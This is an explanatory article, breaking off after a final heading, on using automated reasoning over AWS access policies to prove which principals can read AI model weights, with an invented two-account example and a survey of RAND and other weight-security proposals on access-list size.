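# Proving who can read AI model weights by analysing cloud access policies

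## Model weights in cloud storage and the rules that guard them

A cloud access policy is a machine-readable rule that permits or forbids requests to something a customer keeps in a cloud, such as a file or an encryption key. Automated policy analysis translates these rules into logic and works out which of all possible requests they permit. It can prove that nobody outside an approved list has permission to read an AI model's weights, the files that hold what the model learned in training. If someone else does have permission, it can give an example of a request from them that the rules would allow. Cloud providers use different terms, but those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are useful to learn because AWS has published its access rules and much about the tools that analyse them.

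### What weights are and where copies sit

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that series that training adjusts until the outputs are good. The American research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect weights from theft, estimates that the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best models of its day, take up terabytes of storage.

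A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND names two further requirements, computing power and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network before training). RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures date from 2024 and prices have changed since, but running a stolen model is still far cheaper than training one. Many more people know the architecture than handle the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. The developer can monitor usage and ban accounts only on its own servers, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

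A developer usually has several copies of the same weights. A training run periodically saves its progress to a fast shared file system close to the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Finished weights normally go to object storage, a service that keeps files (objects) in named containers (buckets) and delivers them over the network on request. Backup software takes snapshots, which are copies of a whole disk at one moment, including any weights on it. While the model runs, its weights are also in the accelerators' memory, normally unencrypted.

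Each of these places has its own access rules. A proof about one bucket covers only that bucket, and someone must find the other copies before proving anything about them. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights puts less secure additional copies under the same heading as incorrectly configured security policies. Both let an attacker bypass the main defences. Object storage is still a sensible place to start, because it holds the long-term copy and its rules exist as text that a program can analyse.

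### Principals, accounts and policies

Every request to AWS comes from an identity called a principal. A user is a principal for one person or program, often with a lasting password or access key. A role is a principal with no permanent password. People and programs that take on a role receive temporary credentials with its permissions. Servers that load a model would normally use a role. Users, roles and resources belong to an account, and a company can group several accounts into an organisation. A policy can also name an AWS service or a whole account as a principal.

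A policy consists of statements. Each statement has an effect, Allow or Deny, and a list of actions, such as `s3:GetObject`, which fetches a file from S3, AWS's object storage. A statement usually lists the resources it covers, and it may add conditions, such as requiring the user to have signed in with a second factor. A policy on a resource also names the principals it applies to, which a policy on a role doesn't need to do because the role is the principal. AWS has nine types of policy, some of which can grant access while others can only limit it.

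| Policy type | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | A user, group or role | Grants access |
| Resource-based policy | A bucket, key, role or other resource | Grants access, also to other accounts |
| Access control list | A resource | Grants access to other accounts only |
| Resource share | A resource that one account shares with others | Grants access |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what identity-based policies can grant |
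| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps that session |
| Service control policy (SCP) | An organisation, a unit of it, or an account | Caps the identities there |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | An organisation, a unit of it, or an account | Caps access to the resources there |
| VPC endpoint policy | A private network entrance to AWS | Caps the traffic through it |

SCPs and RCPs are both organisation-level policies. An SCP restricts only the organisation's own identities, while an RCP restricts access to the organisation's resources by anyone, including outsiders. A role has two kinds of policy because it is both an identity and a resource. Its identity-based policy sets what the role may do, and its resource-based policy, called the role trust policy, sets who may assume the role.

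Under the basic rule described by AWS (2025), every request is denied unless a policy allows it, and one matching deny in any applicable policy overrides every allow. The exception is the root user, which comes with each account and has full access by default. SCPs and RCPs still restrict the root user if the account belongs to an organisation.

When the principal and resource are in the same account, an allow in either one's policy is usually enough. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the resulting permissions as the union of what the two policies grant. Role trust policies and key policies are exceptions and must contain an allow themselves. When a request crosses from one account to another, both accounts must allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of a developer who works under a role in one account and tries to save a file to a log bucket in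 another. The request fails because his role's policy denies access to any bucket with "log" in its name. He can save the file to the production bucket because his role's policy allows it and the bucket's policy names his role.

### Reading an encrypted file

According to AWS, S3 has encrypted every new object since January 2023. By default, S3 manages the keys itself, and a reader needs no permission beyond the one for the bucket. A customer can instead choose a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which adds a second check to every download.

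The method is envelope encryption. S3 encrypts the file with a data key, KMS encrypts the data key with the customer's KMS key, and S3 keeps the encrypted data key next to the file. A read then runs as follows:

1. A program, working under some role, asks S3 for the file.
2. S3 checks that the role has permission to get that object.
3. S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS and asks for its decryption, passing along the role's identity.
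4. KMS checks that the same role has permission to decrypt with that KMS key.
5. KMS decrypts the data key and returns it. S3 decrypts the file, removes the data key from memory and delivers the contents.

The fourth step makes the key a useful safeguard, because KMS checks the permissions of the role that asked for the file instead of relying on S3's own authority. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), named after the mechanism that passes the role's identity from one service to the next, explains that the download succeeds only if the role has permission on both the object and the key. A role with only one of these permissions gets an error.

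Every KMS key has exactly one key policy. A role's own policy can open a bucket in the same account even if the bucket policy neither allows nor denies the access, but AWS explains that an allow in an identity-based policy has no effect on a key unless the key policy lets such policies grant access. A deny still applies. Most key policies therefore contain a statement that names the whole account. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, this statement does not itself give any individual role the use of the key. It allows the account's identity-based policies to grant that use, which AWS calls delegation. If a customer creates a key through AWS's programming interface without writing a policy for it, this statement is the entire key policy.

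### Testing, searching and proving

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a logical formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. The unknowns can be strings, numbers or patterns of bits, which suits access policies because they consist largely of role names, file paths and network addresses. To check a claim about access, an analyst writes a formula describing a violation, in which the policies permit a request to read the weights from a principal that is not on the approved list. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they form a counterexample, a specific request that breaks the claim. If it establishes that no such values exist, the claim holds for every request. Sometimes the solver runs out of time and gives neither answer.

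AWS built a tool of this kind, Zelkova, and was describing it to customers by 2019. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, distinguished Zelkova's proofs from heuristics, pattern matching and simulation. The contrast is fair, and it is easiest to see with the two methods most people would try first.

One way to check who can read the weights is to try requests and see what happens. But if a bucket policy has an exception, left over from an old migration, that opens the bucket to anyone connecting from one particular network address, tests from other addresses will miss it. There are about four billion IPv4 addresses alone, and a tester would have to combine them with every role, file name and other detail that a condition can mention. Watching live traffic has the same weakness. *Modeling the AWS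 Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) puts the load on AWS's authorisation engine at about one billion decisions per second, but each decision covers only a request that somebody sent.

The other is to search the text of the policies for wildcards, the asterisks that stand for "anything". This raises false alarms. A sample policy in AWS's documentation lets users change passwords on the resource `*`, but the operation only changes the password of the user who calls it. In the policy on Carlos's role, the asterisks around "log" are in a deny statement, so they remove access. The search also misses some grants of access. A bucket policy can name an outside account, with no asterisk in the principal, and so open the bucket to whichever roles that account's administrators choose. Reading one policy at a time will not show which roles those are.

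### The o-lab example

o-lab is an invented organisation, small enough to check by hand. It has two accounts, with their numbers shortened to three digits. The storage account, 222, holds a bucket called "weights", the KMS key K that encrypts the files in it, and four roles. The research account, 111, holds one role, Trainer. o-lab's approved set, the written list of principals that are supposed to be able to read the weights, is Loader and Release.

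| Role | Account | What its own policy permits | In the approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 222 | Get the objects in "weights"; decrypt with K | Yes |
| Release | 222 | Get the objects in "weights"; decrypt with K | Yes |
| Pipeline | 222 | Take on the role Loader | No |
| KeyAdmin | 222 | Rewrite K's key policy | No |
| Trainer | 111 | Get any object; decrypt with any key | No |

There are also three resource-based policies. The bucket policy lets account 111 get objects. K's key policy delegates access only to account 222. Loader's trust policy lets account 222 assume the role.

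When Loader requests a file, S3 allows it even though the bucket policy does not mention Loader, because the role and bucket are in the same account and Loader's own policy allows the request. S3 then calls KMS to decrypt the file. K's policy does not mention Loader either, but it delegates to account 222, so the allow in Loader's own policy is enough for the key too. No deny applies, so S3 returns the decrypted file. The same steps give Release access. Both are direct readers, which are principals whose current permissions let them fetch and decrypt the files.

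The remaining roles are the reason the policies need checking. Trainer has the broadest policy of the five, and because it is in account 111, each of its requests to the bucket or to K needs an allow from both accounts. Pipeline has no permission on the bucket or the key, but it can ask to become Loader, whose trust policy names the whole account. According to advancedweb.hu's *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples*, the decision then depends on the identity-based policies, and Pipeline's contains the allow. KeyAdmin has no storage rights and cannot decrypt, but AWS warns that anyone who can change a key policy can add permissions for themselves or others. An indirect reader is a principal that could gain access by taking on another role or changing a policy.

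o-lab is simpler than any real company in a few respects. It has no SCPs, RCPs or permissions boundaries, and nobody has attached conditions to any statement. The example also leaves out the root users of the two accounts. A real approved set has to deal with the root user of the storage account in particular, because that identity starts with full access and K's delegation to account 222 extends to it.

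## How small an access list weight-security proposals ask for

A proof about access starts from a claim that includes a list of approved readers. The list for o-lab has two roles. A real developer has to decide how long the list may be, whether to count people or the roles and machines that act for them, and how sure it must be that the list is complete. Most later proposals on these questions build on RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

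### How RAND set its security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, although the conclusion of its report gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were national security officials, six came from the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

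RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and asked the experts how likely each category was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack against an average technology company with basic protection. The experts answered on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each category of attacker. It generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers had scored above 1 on the method it protects against.

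For bribery, amateurs and opportunistic professionals scored 1, while the next category, which includes criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, scored 4. Limits on the number of people with access therefore first appear at SL3, and RAND notes that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders.

These scores are expert judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND calls each score a rough "center of mass" of opinion because some answers were not numerical. Opinions varied widely on human intelligence, the category that includes bribery, though the experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. RAND also describes its levels as benchmarks to help security teams calibrate their defences, not as a standard.

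| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls on access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access only for relevant groups of employees; a log of which account used the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system; hardware security keys for signing in; frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
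| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; no direct reading, even by authorised users; caps on the number of people; two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; special-purpose hardware at every external connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights; nobody works on the system alone; no way to recover a lost key |

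Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. At SL2, the full development team can have access, and researchers may copy the weights to other servers without anyone tracking the copies, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, and employees cannot freely make more copies. SL3 also requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve setting up a new data centre.

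The irrecoverable key policy at SL5 rules out emergency access. RAND allows no alternative way to retrieve a key and no system for requesting an exception, so if someone loses the password or security key that protects the weights, the data are permanently lost. o-lab would fail this requirement because its KeyAdmin role can rewrite the policy of key K to create a new way to use the key.

RAND also suggests that SL5 developers keep production copies of the weights in a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that normally holds encryption keys. The new kind would hold the weights and run or fine-tune the model without being able to output the weights, so the list of people who could read them from the device would be empty. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example and considered SL5 as a whole out of reach.

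### Caps on people and narrower interfaces

At security level 3 (SL3), RAND limits how many people may have access to the weights, with lower caps for more dangerous kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights if the output is limited. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Everyone's permissions must expire unless renewed, and no third-party service may have access. RAND gives no calculation for the three caps.

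The caps go together with a rule about interfaces. A user who can read the weight files can also copy them, so SL3 rules out direct read access and has authorised users work through software that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three ways to do this:

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves specific operations that are hard to misuse. A customer can send text and get text back. A trusted researcher can fine-tune the model by sending inputs forwards and error signals backwards through it. The review has to be careful, because even a function that returns a single weight on request would give away the whole model to someone who called it often enough.
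- **Limited output.** Researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, but the total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers use the weights freely on a computer or network with no outside connection, and no electronic storage enters or leaves the room.

The number of people with access still matters when output is limited. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model, but fifty people working together, or one thief with fifty stolen accounts, would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size, since a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. On that assumption,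 the fifty accounts would need two months. They would also exceed the example total limit of 1 per cent a year within the first month, so the personal quotas are safe only if the total limit applies as well. RAND recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota and gives 50 as an example, which is stricter than its cap of 100 people for the same kind of access.

### The dispute over numbers

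The experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The case for a short list is that an attacker can bribe, threaten, trick or impersonate anyone on it. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is then 18 per cent with 20 people and 63 per cent with 100. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, because one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. But the example shows why the strict camp wanted tens of people rather than hundreds. A short list is still not enough by itself, since 18 per cent a year would be an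 alarming risk for weights that nobody can recall after a leak.

The case against a short access list is that it would disrupt work that people do with the weights. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give full access to the weights and so satisfy none of its three options. A developer that imposed a cap of twenty now would have to stop some of this work or rebuild the tools first.

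RAND would soften the trade-off by narrowing the interfaces to the weights. It argues that most uses of the weights don't need flexible read access, so many people can keep working with a model while very few can copy it. Its caps let 20 people make copies, which is in the range the strict camp wanted, and let a larger number have more constrained access. This seems a sensible compromise, but it relies partly on output limits, which the experts also disagreed about. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

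### Proposals and promises since 2024

The clearest later development is a preference for having two people take part in each access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of requirements for the highest security level, SL5, written for the non-profit SL5 Task Force. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and national security leaders. Some of the researchers behind RAND's levels have also called for a national sprint towards SL5, in an essay for the Institute for Progress.

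The draft would place the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. AI models would run their experiments elsewhere on the network. Two people would have to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Only people with that clearance could enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

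Requiring two authorisers for each operation does not limit how many people can serve as authorisers. In the earlier illustration, an attacker has an 18 per cent chance of compromising at least one of 20 people in a year, but a less than 2 per cent chance of compromising at least two. With 100 people, the chance of compromising at least two rises to 26 per cent. A two-person rule therefore helps most when the list is already short. Good vetting would lower the risk for each person, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

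Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own two-person rule in May 2025, when it activated a set of protections called ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic also listed limits on bandwidth for data leaving its systems and said the security measures were meant to stop non-state attackers.

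That month Anthropic also updated its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. These are people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Ordinary employees stayed within scope. The change weakened ASL-3 with respect to access lists, because the excluded group is largely the group such a list would name. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without that exception. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, Anthropic also promised to act promptly to reduce the risk if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the 2025 terms are not a guide to its present commitments.

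Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions. They add that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the draft does not commit any of the three companies to its rules.

A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines the related question of how a government or an industry body could make developers follow security requirements. For the strictest of its three compliance schemes, it proposes audits, in-person inspections, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The two milder schemes rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors.

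*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so no single access list can cover them. Weights are easier to control because a developer can gather them on secured servers. The report builds on the 2024 levels for weights without replacing them. It also notes that someone with access to the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques that produced them, which gives a developer another reason to keep the list short.

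### Small, complete and proved lists

A company that says it has "only twenty people with access" may mean that it approved twenty people, that it searched its systems and found twenty, or that it has shown its access rules permit nobody else. These claims differ greatly in strength. It also matters whether the company counted people or roles.

| Demand | What the developer must show | Who asks for it |
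|---|---|---|
| A small list | The number of authorised readers is below a limit | RAND at SL3; the experts who wanted the low tens |
| A complete list | Everyone and everything with access is on the list | RAND at SL2, in effect, by asking security teams to track all access |
| A list proved complete | No request from anyone off the list can succeed under the rules | Not among RAND's measures for access lists or the checks that Mitch and colleagues propose |
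| A list of people | Named individuals, whatever roles they use | RAND's caps at SL3; the clearances of Thiergart and colleagues |
| A list of roles or machines | The identities that send requests | RAND's tracking at SL2; the device checks of Thiergart and colleagues |

At SL2, RAND expects the security team to know what every person, machine, service, role and process can access, and to remove unneeded permissions often. It asks for a small access list one level later, at SL3. This order makes sense, because a company cannot tell whether it has met a cap of 20 until it knows who has access.

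A two-person rule also needs a complete access list. If engineers must get a colleague's approval to use the role that reads the weights, someone could still bypass the approval system through a forgotten role that can fetch and decrypt the files. RAND makes a similar point about changes to security-related code, calling it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, for example by accessing files directly.

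RAND does not require proof, at any security level, that an access list is complete. Its benchmarks call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design is correct, only for SL5 hardware components critical to weight security. For access, it relies on logging, reviews and attempted break-ins, including some by an outside team with employee credentials. Thiergart and colleagues want technical enforcement of the two-person rule, for instance by splitting a secret between two people, but their access-control requirements do not include a proof of who can read the weights. A policy proof would therefore exceed what these proposals require, although it would be good evidence for the tracking that RAND wants at SL2.

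Analysing access policies would not directly show that a developer has met a cap on people, because the policies deal with principals, and a principal can stand for any number of people. If 300 engineers can sign in as o-lab's Release role, a list of two roles covers at least 300 people, fifteen times RAND's cap on those who may make copies. Conversely, a thousand servers could load the model through the Loader role without any person ever signing in as Loader. To count the people behind each role, o-lab would need its sign-in records and a list of everyone who can change the programs that use the role. RAND's rule against direct reading suggests that, at SL3, the roles that can fetch and decrypt the weights should belong to reviewed software, and people should work through that software.

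Some proposals also call for checks on the machines. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each AI accelerator in a weight enclave prove its identity cryptographically, using a secret built into the hardware, before it connects to anything. A list of approved accelerators does not identify the people who operate them, so a developer that wants to limit which people have access needs a separate list.

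### The claim for o-lab

o-lab's claim has to be about principals, since those are what its policies control. It should cover every principal in AWS, because an outsider's role could have access as easily as an employee's. The root users are an exception, as the example leaves them out.

The claim should also cover each object separately. RAND warns that even part of a model's weights, such as a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities, so claiming only that nobody else can read the whole bucket would be too weak. The claim also has to hold whatever the time, network address or other details of a request. o-lab's policies currently have no conditions, but a real company's would, and a rule that blocks a reader on one network may let the same reader in from another.

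A principal with permission on only the object or only the key does not make the claim false. Neither does an indirect reader such as Pipeline or KeyAdmin, so indirect readers need a separate claim.

The claim runs in one direction only. It would be true if nobody at all could read the weights, so o-lab must check separately that Loader and Release still work. In full, it reads as follows:

Leaving aside the root users of accounts 111 and 222, the current policies allow no principal other than Loader and Release both to get an object in the bucket "weights" and to decrypt it with K, whatever the request details.

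## Translating an access policy into a logical formula

AWS stores its policies as structured text, but an SMT solver works on formulas, so o-lab's policies must be translated before a solver can check its claim. Zelkova, Amazon's policy analyser, does this automatically. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) sets out the translation rules. They are still current in outline, because in 2025 Barnett and colleagues used Zelkova to translate each policy in their larger model of AWS's authorisation engine. A request for o-lab's weights involves several policies, and each must be translated into a formula before further rules can combine them.

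### Statements and policies as formulas

The translation describes a request with variables. It always includes *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource, and further variables stand for details such as the network address. The aim is to write a formula over these variables that is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows.

A request matches a statement if it matches at least one of the listed principals, one of the actions and one of the resources, and meets every condition. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the formula for a statement S is:

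S = (p = p₁ ∨ p = p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (a = a₁ ∨ a = a₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r = r₁ ∨ r = r₂ ∨ …) ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the principals that the statement lists, a₁ and a₂ its actions, r₁ and r₂ its resources, and C₁ and C₂ its conditions. A policy allows a request if some allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the formulas of the allow statements, D₁, D₂ and so on those of the deny statements, and ¬ means "not", the formula for the whole policy is:

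Policy = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

The order of the statements does not matter. The formula for a policy with no allow statement is always false, which matches AWS's rule of denying access by default. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), which presents a separate tool for summarising policies, builds its formulas the same way.

Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a computer science course whose bucket, cs240, holds an exam and its answers. Policy X lets students get the exam and lets teaching assistants get both files. It has two allow statements and no deny, so its formula is X₀ ∨ X₁, where:

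- X₀ is a = "getObject" ∧ p = "students" ∧ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"
- X₁ is a = "getObject" ∧ p = "tas" ∧ (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

Policy Y takes a different approach. It lets everyone get everything in the bucket and then denies students the answers. Its formula is Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁, where:

- Y₀ is a = "getObject" ∧ r matches "cs240/*"
- Y₁ is a = "getObject" ∧ p = "students" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

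Y₀ does not mention *p* at all. The allow statement has a wildcard as its principal, and any value of *p* would match it.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's central operation tests whether one policy is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another. Policy X meets this condition relative to policy Y if Y allows every request that X allows. In logic, this is the implication X ⇒ Y.

To prove that X implies Y, Zelkova gives the solver the negation, X ∧ ¬Y, which describes a request that X allows and Y does not. Any such request is a counterexample, and if none exists, the implication holds.

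In the course example, X ⇒ Y holds. Every request that X allows is for a file in cs240, so it satisfies Y₀. None of them is a student's request for the answers, so the deny in Y never applies. The reverse implication fails. Y blocks students from the answers but otherwise leaves the bucket open to the public, so teaching assistants can get other files, such as a class roster, and a stranger who is neither a student nor an assistant can download the answers.

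Testing both directions gives one of four results:

| Request that only X allows | Request that only Y allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None exists | None exists | The policies are equivalent |
| None exists | One exists | X is less permissive |
| One exists | None exists | X is more permissive |
| One exists | One exists | The policies are incomparable |

In 2018, Zelkova returned only the result, or "unknown" if it could not determine one. Backes and colleagues planned to also show users the counterexample, which the solver already had to find to reach its answer.

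A user can check a security property with the same comparison by writing the property as a policy. Suppose the university wants to let people fetch files in the department's buckets only from inside its private cloud network. An administrator writes a boundary policy with two allow statements. One allows `getObject` from that network, and the other allows all other actions from anywhere. The administrator then tests whether the real policy is less-or-equally-permissive than the boundary. If it is, the property holds. If it isn't, the counterexample must be an attempt to fetch a file from outside the network, since the boundary allows everything else.

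Without the statement about other actions, the test would report every permission to upload or list files as a violation. A boundary policy is used only for comparison, and nobody attaches it to the bucket. Policy Y fails this test because it lets people download from any network.

A boundary can also be a minimum. The user writes a policy that allows the requests that must succeed, then checks that the real policy allows at least those. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, used Zelkova this way to check that new customers' policies included the permissions it needed. o-lab could use a minimum to check that nobody has accidentally locked out Loader or Release.

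Writing properties as policies saves users from learning a separate language for them. AWS began offering customers such comparisons in November 2023, when it announced custom policy checks for IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for reviewing permissions. One check, *CheckNoNewAccess*, tests whether an updated policy allows anything that the existing policy didn't. To compare a policy with a boundary, the customer submits the boundary in place of the existing policy.

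### Strings and wildcards

Principals, actions and resources are all strings, and so are many of the values in conditions. If the policy gives an exact string, the formula requires the value to equal that string. Patterns take more work to translate. In AWS policies, `*` stands for any number of characters, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one.

Zelkova translates patterns with one or two stars into simple tests of what a string starts with, ends with or contains. It translates other patterns into regular expressions, a more general notation in which a dot means any one character and `.*` means any run of characters.

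| Pattern in the policy | Translation |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | Starts with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| `*240/*Exam` | Contains "240/" and ends with "Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | Starts with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| `cs???/Exam*` | Matches the regular expression `cs.../Exam.*` |
| `cs2*/Exam/*/Results/*` | Matches the regular expression `cs2.*/Exam/.*/Results/.*` |

The translation of `ab*bc` makes an exception for "abc", which starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but has only one "b". The pattern requires two, so "abc" does not match. Zelkova excludes such strings, where the prefix and suffix overlap, one by one.

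The simple tests can go wrong in another way when a pattern has three stars, as in `a*b*c*d`. The tests would require a string that starts with "a", contains "b", contains "c" and ends with "d". The string "acbd" passes all four tests but does not match the pattern, because its "c" comes before its "b". Unlike a regular expression, the tests cannot express the order of the two middle letters. They also cannot express a question mark, which stands for exactly one unknown character at a given place.

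Zelkova could use regular expressions for every pattern, but the simple tests are usually quicker to solve. *Solving String Constraints Using SAT*, which presents a string solver suited to Zelkova's formulas, notes that encoding a prefix test directly is more efficient than using the equivalent regular expression. It also notes that Zelkova's formulas never join two unknown strings. Many other uses of string solvers need this operation, which makes their problems much harder.

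Some of AWS's condition operators are case-sensitive and others are not. If every comparison on a given detail of the request ignores case, Zelkova converts the values to lower case. If a policy applies both kinds of operator to the same detail, this conversion would make the case-sensitive comparison inaccurate. Zelkova instead turns the case-insensitive value into a regular expression that accepts either form of each letter, so that "Uploads" becomes `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`.

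Numbers are easier to translate because a policy can require a number to be equal to, below or above a limit, but cannot add numbers or measure the length of a string.

### Address ranges

Policies often allow access only from a range of network addresses. A range is written as an address followed by a slash and the number of leading bits that have to match. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves eight free, which gives 256 addresses. The range 11.22.0.0/16 fixes the first 16 bits and covers 65,536 addresses.

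Zelkova represents the address as a pattern of 32 bits and uses a mask to ignore the free ones. The mask has a 1 for each bit that counts and a 0 for each bit that doesn't. A bitwise "and" (written &) of the address and the mask keeps the bits that count and sets the others to zero. In hexadecimal notation, with two digits for each of the address's four numbers, the conditions for the two ranges are:

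- 11.22.33.0/24: ipExists ∧ (ip & FFFFFF00) = 0B162100
- 11.22.0.0/16: ipExists ∧ (ip & FFFF0000) = 0B160000

For example, the address 11.22.33.77 is 0B16214D in hexadecimal. The /24 mask turns it into 0B162100, so it is in the /24 range. The /16 mask turns it into 0B160000, so it is also in the larger /16 range. A solver can prove that the /24 condition implies the /16 condition for every address without trying each one. Changing the range in an allow statement from /16 to /24, with no other change, can therefore only make the policy stricter, whereas the same change in a deny statement would remove fewer permissions.

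### Conditions and missing details

The variable ipExists in these formulas is true if the request has a source address for AWS to compare. AWS collects details about each request under named condition keys, but not every request has every key. For instance, the source address is missing when a request reaches AWS through a VPC endpoint, a private network entrance. Zelkova therefore gives each key two variables, one for whether the key is present and one for its value.

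For an ordinary condition, both matter. A condition that accepts the values v₁ or v₂ for a key becomes:

keyExists ∧ (key = v₁ ∨ key = v₂)

Backes and colleagues give the example of a statement that lets anyone list files in the course bucket, on condition that the request comes from the university's private network and asks only for names under "grades/". The formula is:

a = "listBucket" ∧ r = "cs240" ∧ vpcExists ∧ vpc = "vpc-111bbb222" ∧ prefixExists ∧ "grades/" is a prefix of prefix

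The last variable, "prefix", holds the beginning of the file names that the user wants to list. A request from the user bob, on the right network, to list names under "grades/2018/final/" satisfies the formula. If bob left out the prefix, prefixExists would be false and the statement would not match.

Other operators treat a missing key differently. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* sets out the rules, which lead to these formulas for a condition with a single value v:

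| Condition on a key | Formula | Result if the key is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | keyExists ∧ key = v | False |
| `StringNotEquals` | keyExists ⇒ key ≠ v | True |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | keyExists ⇒ key = v | True |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | keyExists ⇒ key = v | True |
| `Null` with the value `false` | keyExists | False |

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, which is why three of these conditions hold when the key is missing. Backes and colleagues' general formula for conditions begins with keyExists, so it suits `StringEquals` but would be wrong for `StringNotEquals`. For example, a deny statement for callers whose department is not "research" also blocks callers with no department recorded, and an analyser that missed this would report access that doesn't exist. If the same condition were in an allow statement, the mistake would make the analyser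 miss access that does exist.

`ForAllValues` is meant for keys that can have several values in one request, such as a list of tags. It requires every value in the request to match one of the values in the policy. If the request has no values for the key, none can fail to match, so the condition is true. According to AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*, the same happens if the key is present but has an empty value, such as an empty string. In the formula, keyExists therefore has to mean that the key is present and has a non-empty value. AWS advises caution with this operator in allow statements and suggests adding a `Null` condition to check that the key is present.

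`ForAllValues` can open a resource to everyone. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both meant to accept messages only from one source. The version with an ordinary comparison works. With `ForAllValues`, a request without the source key satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova's built-in check correctly marked only the `ForAllValues` version as open to the world. A person skimming the two versions would probably think the extra word made the policy stricter.

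### Hard in theory, quick in practice

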